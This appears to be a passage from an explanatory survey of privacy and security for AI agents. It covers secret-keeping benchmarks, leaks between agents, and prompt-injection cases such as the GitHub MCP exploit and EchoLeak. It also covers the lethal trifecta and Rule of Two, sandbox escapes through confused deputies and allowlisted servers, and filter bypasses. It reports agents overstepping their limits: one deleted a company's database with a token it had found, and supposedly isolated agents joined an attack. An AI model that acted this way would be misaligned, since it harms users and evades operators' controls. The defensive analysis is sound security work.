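In each transcript, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party, and say that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something that everyone needs to know. The colleague and a fifth person then join, and the model is instructed to write a summary for all five while preserving privacy. GPT-4 summarized each transcript ten times. It included the secret in 39% of its summaries, and for 80% of the transcripts at least one of the ten summaries leaked it. ChatGPT leaked the secret in 57% of its summaries. InstructGPT, an older model, leaked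 it in only 9% but left out the information everyone needed in 64%.

The 39% figure comes from one 2023 model, so it is a poor guide to current models. *PrivAct* (2026) trained models to protect privacy in other tasks and found that they also improved on this benchmark. But people in these transcripts say outright what is secret and from whom. In the later MuPPET chats, the model has to infer this, and even GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked often.

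In a larger study, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 26 models could keep a secret from some users while serving others. They gave each model a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and a list of the people authorised to see it, and told it to give those people the full content and refuse everyone else. The 216 scenarios ran for up to ten rounds of conversation. In some, unauthorised users simply asked for the content. In others, they falsely claimed to be authorised, pressed the model to hurry, or played a role.

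The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised users to whom the agent neither revealed the secret nor granted access. The utility score is the percentage of authorised users who received what they asked for. A selection of the results:

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
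| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two models that best protected private information failed about four in ten authorised users. GLM-5.3, an open model, came closest to both protecting information and serving authorised users. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. The study does not cover the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. The test is also easier than a shared channel in one respect, because it scores a separate reply to each user. In a shared channel everyone sees the same answer, so a model can't give information to the authorised people without revealing it to the rest.

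GPT-5.2's perfect score depended on other users being in the conversation. When Yang and colleagues reran the same scenarios with only one user speaking to the agent at a time, GPT-5.2 leaked the secret in 32% of conversations with the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, kept the secret better when alone with the attacker. The models and the rule they were supposed to follow were the same in both settings. Even without this result, zero leaks in 216 conversations would not guarantee secrecy, because that count is statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1.4%, and a real attacker can keep trying new approaches.

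When secrecy depends on a model's discretion, developers can therefore measure and lower the leak rate, but they can't guarantee that nothing leaks. Withholding a document from the model can provide that guarantee, because no question or injected instruction can get the model to repeat the salary list if it never enters the model's context. The guarantee depends on correct permissions, a correct member list and no other route to the same data, such as memory. Ordinary software can enforce those conditions, and engineers can check them without predicting what a model will say.

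This works only if the method for choosing what to withhold is reliable. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) splits the meeting task between models. One extracts the information and another writes the summary. The second model can receive either everything, with the private parts marked, or only the public parts. Giving it only the public parts removes the risk that it misreads the marks, but also removes some useful context. A language model still has to classify each part as public or private, and if it labels a private part public, the secret is passed on. An access list doesn't depend on a model's classification, but it can't sort the sentences of a meeting in which nobody labelled anything.

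### Messages between agents

An agent's audience may include other agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing. To prepare it, the agent had sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent.

The researchers built 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business, half of them without an attacker, and recorded 4,979 runs. When several agents worked together, sensitive data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But it leaked into messages between agents in 68.8% of runs and into shared memory in 46.7%. Checking only the final output would have missed the leak in about 42% of runs.

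A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. The study counted a leak whenever any of the others appeared where the task didn't require it, even though usually no unauthorised person had read anything. It therefore measures whether agents share only what is necessary, which is a stricter goal than keeping secrets from outsiders. The goal is reasonable because messages and memory often end up in logs.

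The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, all old by now. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested somewhat newer models in conversations between agents with private information. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 often revealed much of their information by the second or third round. GPT-5 took longer to leak information, but all the models eventually did.

How often agents leak information also depends on the software framework that connects them. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared eight frameworks, counting only disclosures that the scenario's policy didn't allow. The rate was about 0.3% for Google's ADK, 21% for CrewAI and 24% for LangGraph, and AutoGen leaked most often. A low rate doesn't always mean good protection. LlamaIndex rarely leaked, but only 36% of its disclosed values that the researchers could check were correct, compared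 with 87% for AutoGen.

The audience-intersection rule also applies to messages between agents. The audience for such a message is everyone who can read the receiving agent's replies, memory or logs. Suppose the finance chief's agent asks a chart-drawing agent for help, and anyone in the company can question the chart-drawing agent about its past work. The request may then contain only what everyone in the company is allowed to see. An agent that forgets each job when it finishes and keeps no readable logs could safely receive more.

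## How do permitted tool calls add up to a forbidden result?

An agent can't leak a document it never receives, but it needs some information to be useful. Suppose Alice lets her agent read her documents, browse the web and send mail. Each tool works as its maker promised, but Alice hasn't approved any particular sequence of calls, because none exists yet. In an ordinary program, a developer writes the sequence in advance, and a reviewer can read it. An agent chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one, so a web page it has just opened can influence what it does next.

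Nobody can review every sequence of tool calls beforehand. Ten tools allow 100,000 different sequences of five calls, even before counting the files, addresses and messages each call could involve. Asking Alice to confirm each call has the same weakness as a series of consent screens, because a request to send a message looks harmless unless she remembers which document the agent opened four calls earlier.

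Sometimes an attacker's text steers the agent into a harmful sequence of tool calls. But an agent can also reach a forbidden result without an attacker, while doing what its user asked.

### When a stranger's text steers the agent

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with a user's repositories, where GitHub stores each project's code. The agent can read issues, which are bug reports that anyone may file on a public repository. It can also read the user's private repositories, and it can create pull requests, which are proposed changes that everyone can see if the repository is public.

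Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how permitted tool calls can combine to leak private data. On a demonstration account, the user asked an agent running Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained a prompt injection, which led the agent to copy private information into a public pull request, including details of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. The agent's app asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

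Invariant Labs found no faulty code in the server and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem with server patches alone. It proposed letting an agent use only one repository per session. This blocks the leak, because the issue and the private data are in different repositories, but it also blocks honest work that involves two repositories. (Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules.)

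GitHub has since added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys, though this wouldn't detect a salary. In December, it began removing hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, but visible instructions remain. It also introduced an optional lockdown mode, which in public repositories shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the code. That addresses the demonstrated leak directly, but an agent in lockdown mode can't sort bug reports submitted by the public.

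Lockdown mode itself interacted badly with another feature, the option to share one server among many users. OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that a shared server in lockdown mode used the credentials of whoever had connected first for everyone's lockdown checks. If Alice connected before Bob, the server used Alice's permissions to decide which authors Bob's agent could trust. GitHub fixed this in version 1.1.2.

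The other well-known case from 2025 involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using its user's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how four ordinary functions met:

- Copilot read mail from outsiders along with internal documents.
- Its answers could include images.
- The user's app fetched those images automatically, and a request for an image can carry data in its address.
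- A Microsoft Teams service fetched content from other sites to make previews.

Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, to keep data from reaching outsiders' servers. But the Teams service was on the approved list, and it forwarded requests to sites that weren't. An outsider could therefore obtain internal data by sending one e-mail, without the recipient clicking anything. The case was partly a chain of bugs, because the filters for prompt injections and outside links also had gaps. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

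According to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), vendors usually fix such cases by blocking the route the data left by. That works when one company controls the whole product, but not when a user combines tools from different makers.

### When nobody attacks

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give an example with no hostile text. A user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for a manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It infers that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report.

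None of the four results reveals this alone, so this is another rule with joint preconditions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares this to combining database queries, as Carol could do with two payroll totals, but warns that database remedies such as auditing queries and adding noise to answers don't transfer directly to agents. The audience-intersection rule would protect the user here, but it would also block the expense report, because the manager has no right to open the user's bank statement.

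Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 artificial cases like this and tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Warnings in the prompt helped only slightly. The researchers started from each sensitive conclusion and placed a piece of it in every tool result the task required. The figures therefore show that models rarely withhold a sensitive conclusion they don't need to mention, but not how often such conclusions arise in ordinary work.

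A company can also have explicit rules that a plan breaks. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, studied a common arrangement in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a request into steps for other agents. In one of their scenarios, an employee asks for live customer account figures that board members can view on their own devices. The orchestrator plans three steps:

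1. Extract the customer records.
2. Reformat them for a reporting tool.
3. Publish them to an outside workspace that refreshes automatically.

Each step is routine, but together the steps send personal data outside the company without the data protection agreement that company policy requires. Ahad and colleagues call the employee an attacker, but the employee only submits one polite request, which someone who had never read the policy could also submit.

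They tested 14 such requests in finance, information security and personnel work. Ten of the resulting plans, or 71%, broke company policy by the study's criteria. According to the paper's summary, every step passed six families of safety classifier, which are programs that score text for signs of harm. But in the detailed results, only four families flagged none of the 42 steps. A fifth flagged 16 of them, along with 7 of 24 steps from harmless plans. The sixth, which examined whole plans, flagged 11 of the 14 and all eight harmless ones. Flags from the last two families therefore didn't help distinguish bad plans from good ones.

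One real counterexample would disprove the assumption that a plan is safe whenever its steps pass these classifiers, so 14 scenarios are enough for that. They are too few to estimate a rate, because even in a random sample, ten out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 92%. This sample was not random, since the researchers had a language model write requests that would sound legitimate and cause harm only in combination. The same model then planned the steps, and no plan ran on a live company system.

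The study also reports that stronger planners break policy more often, but it compared so few plans that the difference could easily be chance. A smaller model produced violating plans for only five of the 14 requests, but it failed to produce any plan for five others. Five of its nine plans (56%) therefore broke policy, compared with 71% for the stronger model.

Checks on the whole plan caught all ten violations and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. One check was a language model that had to name the policy clause a plan broke. It could not have missed a violation, because its verdict was part of the study's definition of one. The more informative result is that a set of fixed rules, which looked for patterns such as bulk retrieval followed by an outside destination, caught nine of the ten, also with no false alarms. With only eight harmless plans, however, the true rate of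 false alarms could still be as high as about 31%.

### Could a better check on each step work?

Ahad and colleagues claim to prove that no improvement in checking individual steps can close this gap. They define a plan's fragmentation score as

FS = 1 − (the highest score that any classifier gives any step).

If classifiers block any step whose score reaches a threshold τ, the plan gets through exactly when FS > 1 − τ. This theorem is correct, but it only restates that a plan gets through when no step reaches the threshold. A better classifier would score the steps differently, and the theorem doesn't limit those scores.

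The study's own evidence also counts against the claim. A language model checking the plans for policy violations found one within a single step in all 14 scenarios, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that the violations are "not step-invisible". The classifiers were mostly built to detect things like toxic language, so it is unsurprising that they missed breaches of a company's data policy.

There is a sounder argument for a narrower claim. Suppose a company permits two plans:

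- Export customer records, then save the file on the company's server.
- Export the public price list, then publish the file to an outside workspace.

A policy can forbid exporting customer records and then publishing the file to an outside workspace, while permitting two other plans that each include one of those steps. A check that looks at each step alone can't enforce this policy, however sophisticated it is, because it can only stop the forbidden plan by blocking a step that one of the permitted plans needs.

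This argument assumes that the publishing step looks the same whichever file it handles. If the step shows that the file contains customer records, a good check can stop it. Checking steps one at a time can therefore work if each step includes a reliable record of where its data came from, but the check is then using information about the rest of the plan.

### Two rules of thumb

Most people who connect tools to an agent have no written policy for every combination. Willison's rule for them names three powers, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that has all three is open to data theft by prompt injection. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, for a different reason each time:

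| The agent has | It lacks | Why a stranger can't use it to steal private data |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and an outside channel | Untrusted content | The stranger's instructions never reach it |
| Private data and untrusted content | An outside channel | It may obey, but it can't send the data out |
| Untrusted content and an outside channel | Private data | It may obey, but it has nothing private to send |

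The rule forbids only one of the eight possible combinations of the three powers. Banning all access to private data would also prevent the theft, but it would rule out agents that no stranger can reach.

Browser developers already had a similar rule. Since 2019, Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* has told programmers to avoid combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. The security team generally refuses a feature that has all three.

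Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on both. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. "Change state" covers actions like deleting a file or making a payment. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed its inclusion because the trifecta covers only data theft.

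Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. It can browse the web with no private access, then permanently turn off communication and open internal files. The agent has all three properties over the course of the session, but it can never send anything after seeing private data. The order matters because theft requires the agent to receive both the stranger's text and the private data before it sends the message. Restoring communication later in the same session would make theft possible again.

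Both rules depend on recognising every channel, and some are easy to miss. Willison noted in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to its own user without approval. The messages could contain images, and opening a message then sent requests to outside sites. Claude's page-reading tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but not ones the agent had built out of private data. It could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and a researcher showed that its choice of links could reveal the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following those links. Another agent can also be a channel, so the rules have to treat agents that can pass text to each other as one agent, as in Spera's three-capability example.

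### What the rules exclude

An inbox assistant is an obvious use for an agent, and it has all three properties because it reads mail from strangers, searches private messages and sends replies. Meta suggests letting it read mail only from trusted senders, write only to trusted recipients, or send nothing until a person has checked the draft. Each option makes the assistant less useful. For instance, a company's sales inbox exists to receive mail from people the company doesn't know.

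Meta's other examples restrict the agent in similar ways. A travel agent has to ask before every booking, a research agent has to browse without the user's logins, and a coding agent has to ignore material from unapproved authors. Meta admits that some popular uses, such as background tasks that nobody is watching, will be hard to fit into the rule.

Human approval is also a weak substitute for taking a power away from the agent. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent. The researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow the agent's actions, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

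In a separate test of auto mode, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. If such results hold up, people could safely let agents do some of the work that the rules of thumb forbid. But researchers had also reported near-zero attack success rates for earlier defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and most failed more than 90% of the time. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and still prefers to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach.

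OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes that approach by restricting outgoing network requests. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers, but there are fewer ways to use it to send data out. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

### What the rules miss

An agent can do harm with only two of the three properties. Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair "safe". Glama (2025) reproduces an update in which Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do damage without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

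An agent can also cause harm through a person who acts on its output. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* summarises reports that an internal agent at Meta posted incorrect technical advice on a company forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, and sensitive data became accessible to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours. The agent only had to post text, because an authorised employee took the steps that exposed the data.

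The expense report also falls outside both rules, because no stranger's text was involved. An agent's own mistakes fall outside them as well, however destructive. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with its backups. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but the hosting company, Railway, also accepted it for deletions.

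Reading project files and calling Railway were both ordinary actions for a coding agent. Nobody had injected any text, and the damage required no channel to an outsider, so the trifecta did not apply. The Rule of Two permits an agent to have sensitive access and change state as long as it reads no untrustworthy input. One of Meta's examples is such a coding agent. Meta says the rule is not enough to protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

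OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized". A token limited to web domains would have stopped this deletion. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that Railway recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Such a delay gives people time to reverse a deletion, whether it resulted from a stranger's instructions or a mistake by an agent or a person.

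## What does a sandbox promise, and what does it assume about the programs around it?

Delaying deletions limits the damage after an agent acts, while a sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach, whatever the model decides to do. Developers want such a limit because people don't supervise agents closely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the agent's own user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Only blocking the connection or access to the credentials file would have stopped the transfer.

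Sandboxes offer three kinds of isolation. File isolation limits which files the code can read or change, process isolation keeps any programs the code starts under the same limits, and network isolation limits where the code can connect. All three depend on how other programs behave, and those programs usually come from other companies.

### What the developers promise

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on the user's own machine. Vercel Sandbox runs customers' code on Vercel's servers. Their default settings differ:

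| | Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Codex | Vercel Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Files** | Commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but can read almost the whole computer | Commands can write only to the workspace, where Git data and agent settings are read-only | Code works inside its own virtual machine |
| **Processes** | Programs that a command starts have the same limits | The same | Each virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel |
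| **Network** | No domains allowed until someone approves them | Off | Open, unless the customer restricts it |

A brief description of a sandbox can be broader than the protection it provides by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes file isolation as ensuring that Claude can access or modify only specific directories. But according to Anthropic's detailed documentation, sandboxed commands can by default read files anywhere on the computer, including ones that hold credentials. The sandbox is also off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands, so Claude's own file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

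File and network isolation also depend on each other. If Alice's agent can read her keys, allowing it to reach one broad domain may supply the last capability in a forbidden combination, like the one in Spera's three-capability example. An agent with no network access may also be able to change a program that later runs with network access. Anthropic therefore advises users who loosen one kind of isolation to check that they haven't undone a restriction on the other.

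### Files that outside programs act on

File isolation promises that sandboxed code can change only certain folders. This keeps the rest of the computer safe, as people expect it to, only if nothing outside the sandbox acts on the files written inside it.

Many programs on a developer's machine act on the files in a project. An editor may read a project's settings to decide which programs to start, and Git can run scripts stored with the project. In July 2026, Pillar Security reported that coding agents from Cursor, OpenAI and Google could write files that trusted programs outside the sandbox then acted on, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The outside programs were confused deputies, because they acted for the agent with the developer's permissions.

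Cursor fixed its flaw in version 3.0.0. OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid a bounty for the report. Google accepted two reports about its Antigravity tool as valid but did not patch the flaws, which it considered hard to exploit. Pillar replied that exploiting them only requires a developer to trust a malicious project, which is an everyday risk with these tools. Developers often open strangers' code to review it. Google's argument may justify fixing other flaws first, but the sandbox's guarantee still doesn't hold. Three reports described a related problem in Anthropic's Claude Code, which acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

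Both Claude Code and Codex protect some files inside the folders where the agent may write. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three protected locations, which hold settings for agents and Git's data. Claude Code's list is longer and includes the settings of two popular families of code editors. But, as with Hardy's billing file, someone has to extend the list whenever a new program starts treating a project file as instructions, and the agent's developer may never hear of that program.

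No list can make the assumption completely true, because a coding agent's job is to write programs for people to run. A sandbox could more realistically promise that nothing outside it will act on the agent's files until someone has reviewed them. Another option is to move the editor and its extensions into the same container or virtual machine as the agent, so that programs acting on the files have the same limits as the agent.

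### An allowed address that leads elsewhere

Network isolation promises that sandboxed code can connect only to approved addresses. This confines data to those addresses only if nobody can use one of them to reach others.

The documentation for these sandboxes doesn't promise that a hostname allowlist will confine traffic to approved sites. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, an allowlist "constrains which hostname a connection negotiates", but the request may still reach a different site on the same infrastructure. Vercel recommends approving narrow addresses whose servers host nothing else. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's network filter relies on the hostname the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default. Codex can refuse hostnames that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI says this check reduces the risk without eliminating it.

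In October 2026, the security company AIR reported that an agent in Vercel Sandbox could get data to an unapproved server through an approved one. The sandbox itself never contacted the unapproved server, so the firewall had no forbidden connection to block. Microsoft's Teams service was a similar intermediary in the Copilot case. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the Vercel flaw. Its chief technology officer told Smalley that Vercel needed time to find a fix and didn't yet know what form it would take (*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, 2026).

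Data sent to an approved address can also end up with the wrong person. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to connect to Anthropic's service. Text in a malicious file led Cowork to upload a user's files to that service, but into an attacker's account. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Anthropic fixed the problem by letting through only requests that carry the session's own token.

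Another protection is to keep credentials outside the sandbox, where other software adds them to approved requests. The agent can then use a key without seeing it. This assumes that the software checks where each request goes. Docker Sandboxes, another tool for running coding agents, recorded which destinations a developer had approved for an add-on but didn't check them again on later runs. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that a malicious update to the add-on could therefore redirect the developer's keys. The flaw affected keys for 13 services. Docker fixed it in a version released on 30 November 2026.

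### A filter and a shell that read commands differently

Process isolation promises the same limits for every program the agent starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. The operating system enforces these limits while the programs run, so the limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it.

But some tools don't work inside a sandbox, and some agents have no sandbox at all. A software filter then decides which commands may run with the user's full permissions, often by checking their text. This works only if the filter and the shell, the program that runs the commands, interpret that text the same way.

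Adversa AI tested this assumption on 11 open-source agents and found that it failed in ten, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). The filters in those ten could approve a command that the shell then interpreted as something harmful. Only Continue, which combined several checks, blocked every bypass that Adversa AI tried. Better filters help, but running the agent inside an operating-system sandbox matters more, because a command that slips past the filter still can't exceed the sandbox's limits. Without a sandbox, that command has all the user's permissions.

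Claude Code has both layers. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, normally after asking. But if Alice has written a rule that lets the command run without asking, the rule also approves the retry, even if she wrote it assuming the command would always be sandboxed. Anthropic documents this behaviour and provides a setting that forbids such retries.

Exceptions can also weaken a sandbox when combined with file access. Docker's tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users can exempt the Docker commands they need. Some of those commands take instructions from a file in the project folder, where the agent can write. Anthropic warns that Claude could write that file and then run the command outside the sandbox.

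Operators often expect isolation to keep agents separate from one another too. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells them to use separate environments for workloads that must not share data. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another in July, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company.

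### Does prior access excuse a flaw in Claude Cowork?

When Claude Cowork is used on a person's own computer (the host), it runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. In July 2026, the security company Armadin reported that an attacker could gain full control inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and remove its network limits. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026).

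This is a good answer if the promise is that the virtual machine protects the host. The sandbox exists to stop code from getting out, but the reported chain starts on the host and goes into the virtual machine. An attacker who can already run programs as Alice can usually read her files and connect to the internet without going through Cowork.

The answer doesn't address the concern about visibility. Many companies install security software that watches employees' computers for suspicious programs. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* confirms that this software can't see inside the virtual machine. An intruder with access to Alice's computer could therefore work inside the virtual machine without this software seeing it, and with no network limits. Requiring prior access to the host doesn't make this less serious, because the security software is there to catch intruders who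 already have that access.

Code running on the host is sometimes a realistic possibility. In Cowork's local sessions, the agent's main program and local MCP servers run there, and Pillar's findings about other agents show that files written inside a sandbox can lead to code running outside it. Nobody has reported this for Cowork, so the findings don't show that Armadin's chain could start inside the sandbox. But the chain's precondition, code running on the host, needs checking whenever someone adds a tool.

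Administrators can retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Cowork now runs on Anthropic's servers by default. Security software on Alice's computer can't observe those sessions either, but they don't put a virtual machine on her computer where an intruder could hide.

### A kernel with a list of assumptions

Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them, but praises Anthropic's account of its own sandbox. Still, a list of known limitations includes only those people have thought of so far. seL4's developers can list limitations more systematically because they have a mathematical proof.

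seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls how programs use memory and communicate. It grants access through capabilities, in Hardy's sense. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, its binary code does what its specification describes "and nothing more". Further proofs cover integrity, which means that programs can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that they can't learn data without permission. Not every proof applies to every type of processor and configuration.

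seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for these results to hold, including:

- About 340 lines of low-level code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the proof's model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can access memory directly are absent or behave properly.
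- For confidentiality, information travels only through channels in the model, which leaves out leaks through timing.

A computer checks seL4's proof, so a forgotten assumption normally shows up as a step that doesn't follow. The developers admit an exception for part of the reasoning about memory, where they had to list the necessary conditions themselves and the proof would not reveal a missing one.

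An operator can review a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code. That would help with agents, because most sandboxes rely on much larger kernels that nobody has proved correct. Vercel Sandbox uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $50,000 for each flaw in its sandbox, from a total of $1 million, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026). By October, a researcher had found a previously unknown KVM flaw that they said allowed an escape from a virtual machine to the host. Vercel's chief executive confirmed the flaw, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). At Anthropic, standard components had held up while the company's own additions failed. That is a good reason to inspect custom parts first, but the KVM case shows that standard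 parts can fail too.

A verified kernel would not have prevented the failures that Pillar, AIR and Adversa AI reported, because all three could happen while the kernel met its specification. An editor that acts on a file in a shared folder is using access it was given. An approved server that passes data on is a different computer, and a command filter is an ordinary program running above the kernel. Trustworthy Systems says formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A coding agent also needs ordinary development tools, which usually means running Linux on top of seL4, and the proof doesn't cover Linux.

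### An assumption table for a coding agent

Operators can still borrow the habit of listing assumptions. Suppose Alice's coding agent may edit one project folder, download packages from one public registry, and use GitHub with a token that software outside the sandbox adds to its requests. Her table might look like this:

| Promise | Assumption | What could make it false | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
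| The agent affects only the project folder | Nothing outside acts on its files before a person reviews them | An editor extension, a Git script or an automatic build | Alice, whenever she adds or updates a tool |
| The agent can't read Alice's other keys | The sandbox blocks every place where she keeps them | A new tool that stores a key somewhere else | Alice, since Claude Code, for example, has no built-in list of credentials to block |
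| Commands stay in the sandbox | The filter and the shell agree about every exception | A broad exception, an old approval rule or a retry | The agent's developer tests the filter, and Alice reviews her rules |
| Data goes only to the registry and GitHub | Neither passes data on or lets a stranger collect it there | A public page, another person's account or a forwarding feature | Alice, before she approves each address |
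| The GitHub token goes only to GitHub | The software checks the destination of every request | An add-on that changes its destination | The sandbox's developer |
| Code can't escape to the host | The kernel and the virtual machine software work correctly | A flaw like the one in KVM | Their maintainers and outside researchers |
| The sandbox is on | It starts successfully every time | A missing package or an unsupported system | Alice, by making the agent stop if the sandbox fails |

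Now suppose Alice installs an editor extension that runs the project's tests whenever a file changes. She hasn't changed the sandbox's settings, and the agent's developer doesn't know about the extension. But the agent can write tests, and the extension will run them outside the sandbox with Alice's permissions. Those tests can read her keys and connect to any address, so the promises about files, keys and data all fail. Alice can restore these promises by moving the extension into the sandbox, or by turning off automatic test runs and reviewing the tests before she runs them.

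## How can a permission rule cover the whole system?

Alice's editor extension broke several promises without changing any sandbox setting, because each setting covers only one component. Many promises cover several. Suppose Alice's company has this policy: customer records never reach a channel that outsiders can read. Every month, her agent does a task in three steps:

1. Query the company database for customers whose contracts are about to expire.
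2. Fill in a report template with the results.
3. Post the report in a chat channel.

Only employees can read the staff channel, but both employees and outside consultants can read the partner channel. The report may go to the staff channel but not to the partner channel. The agent's other work includes posting price lists from the same database to the partner channel. A good rule has to block the forbidden post and allow the other two.

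### A permission for each resource and action

In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a tree, so permission to read a year covers all its months. When the agent makes a call, code supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and blocks the call if anything is left. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read June could not read July or add an event in June.

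Alice's agent would need permission to read customer records, read prices, and post in both channels. AC4A would then stop it from deleting records or posting anywhere else. But AC4A would let the agent post the report in the partner channel, because it checks each call separately and the agent has permission both to read the records and to post there. Alice could withdraw permission to read customer records before granting permission to post to partners, but the agent might still have the records in its context.

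### A table of which tool may follow which

A rule can instead cover two calls at once. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define a composition policy as a function

ρ: T × T → {allow, deny, audit},

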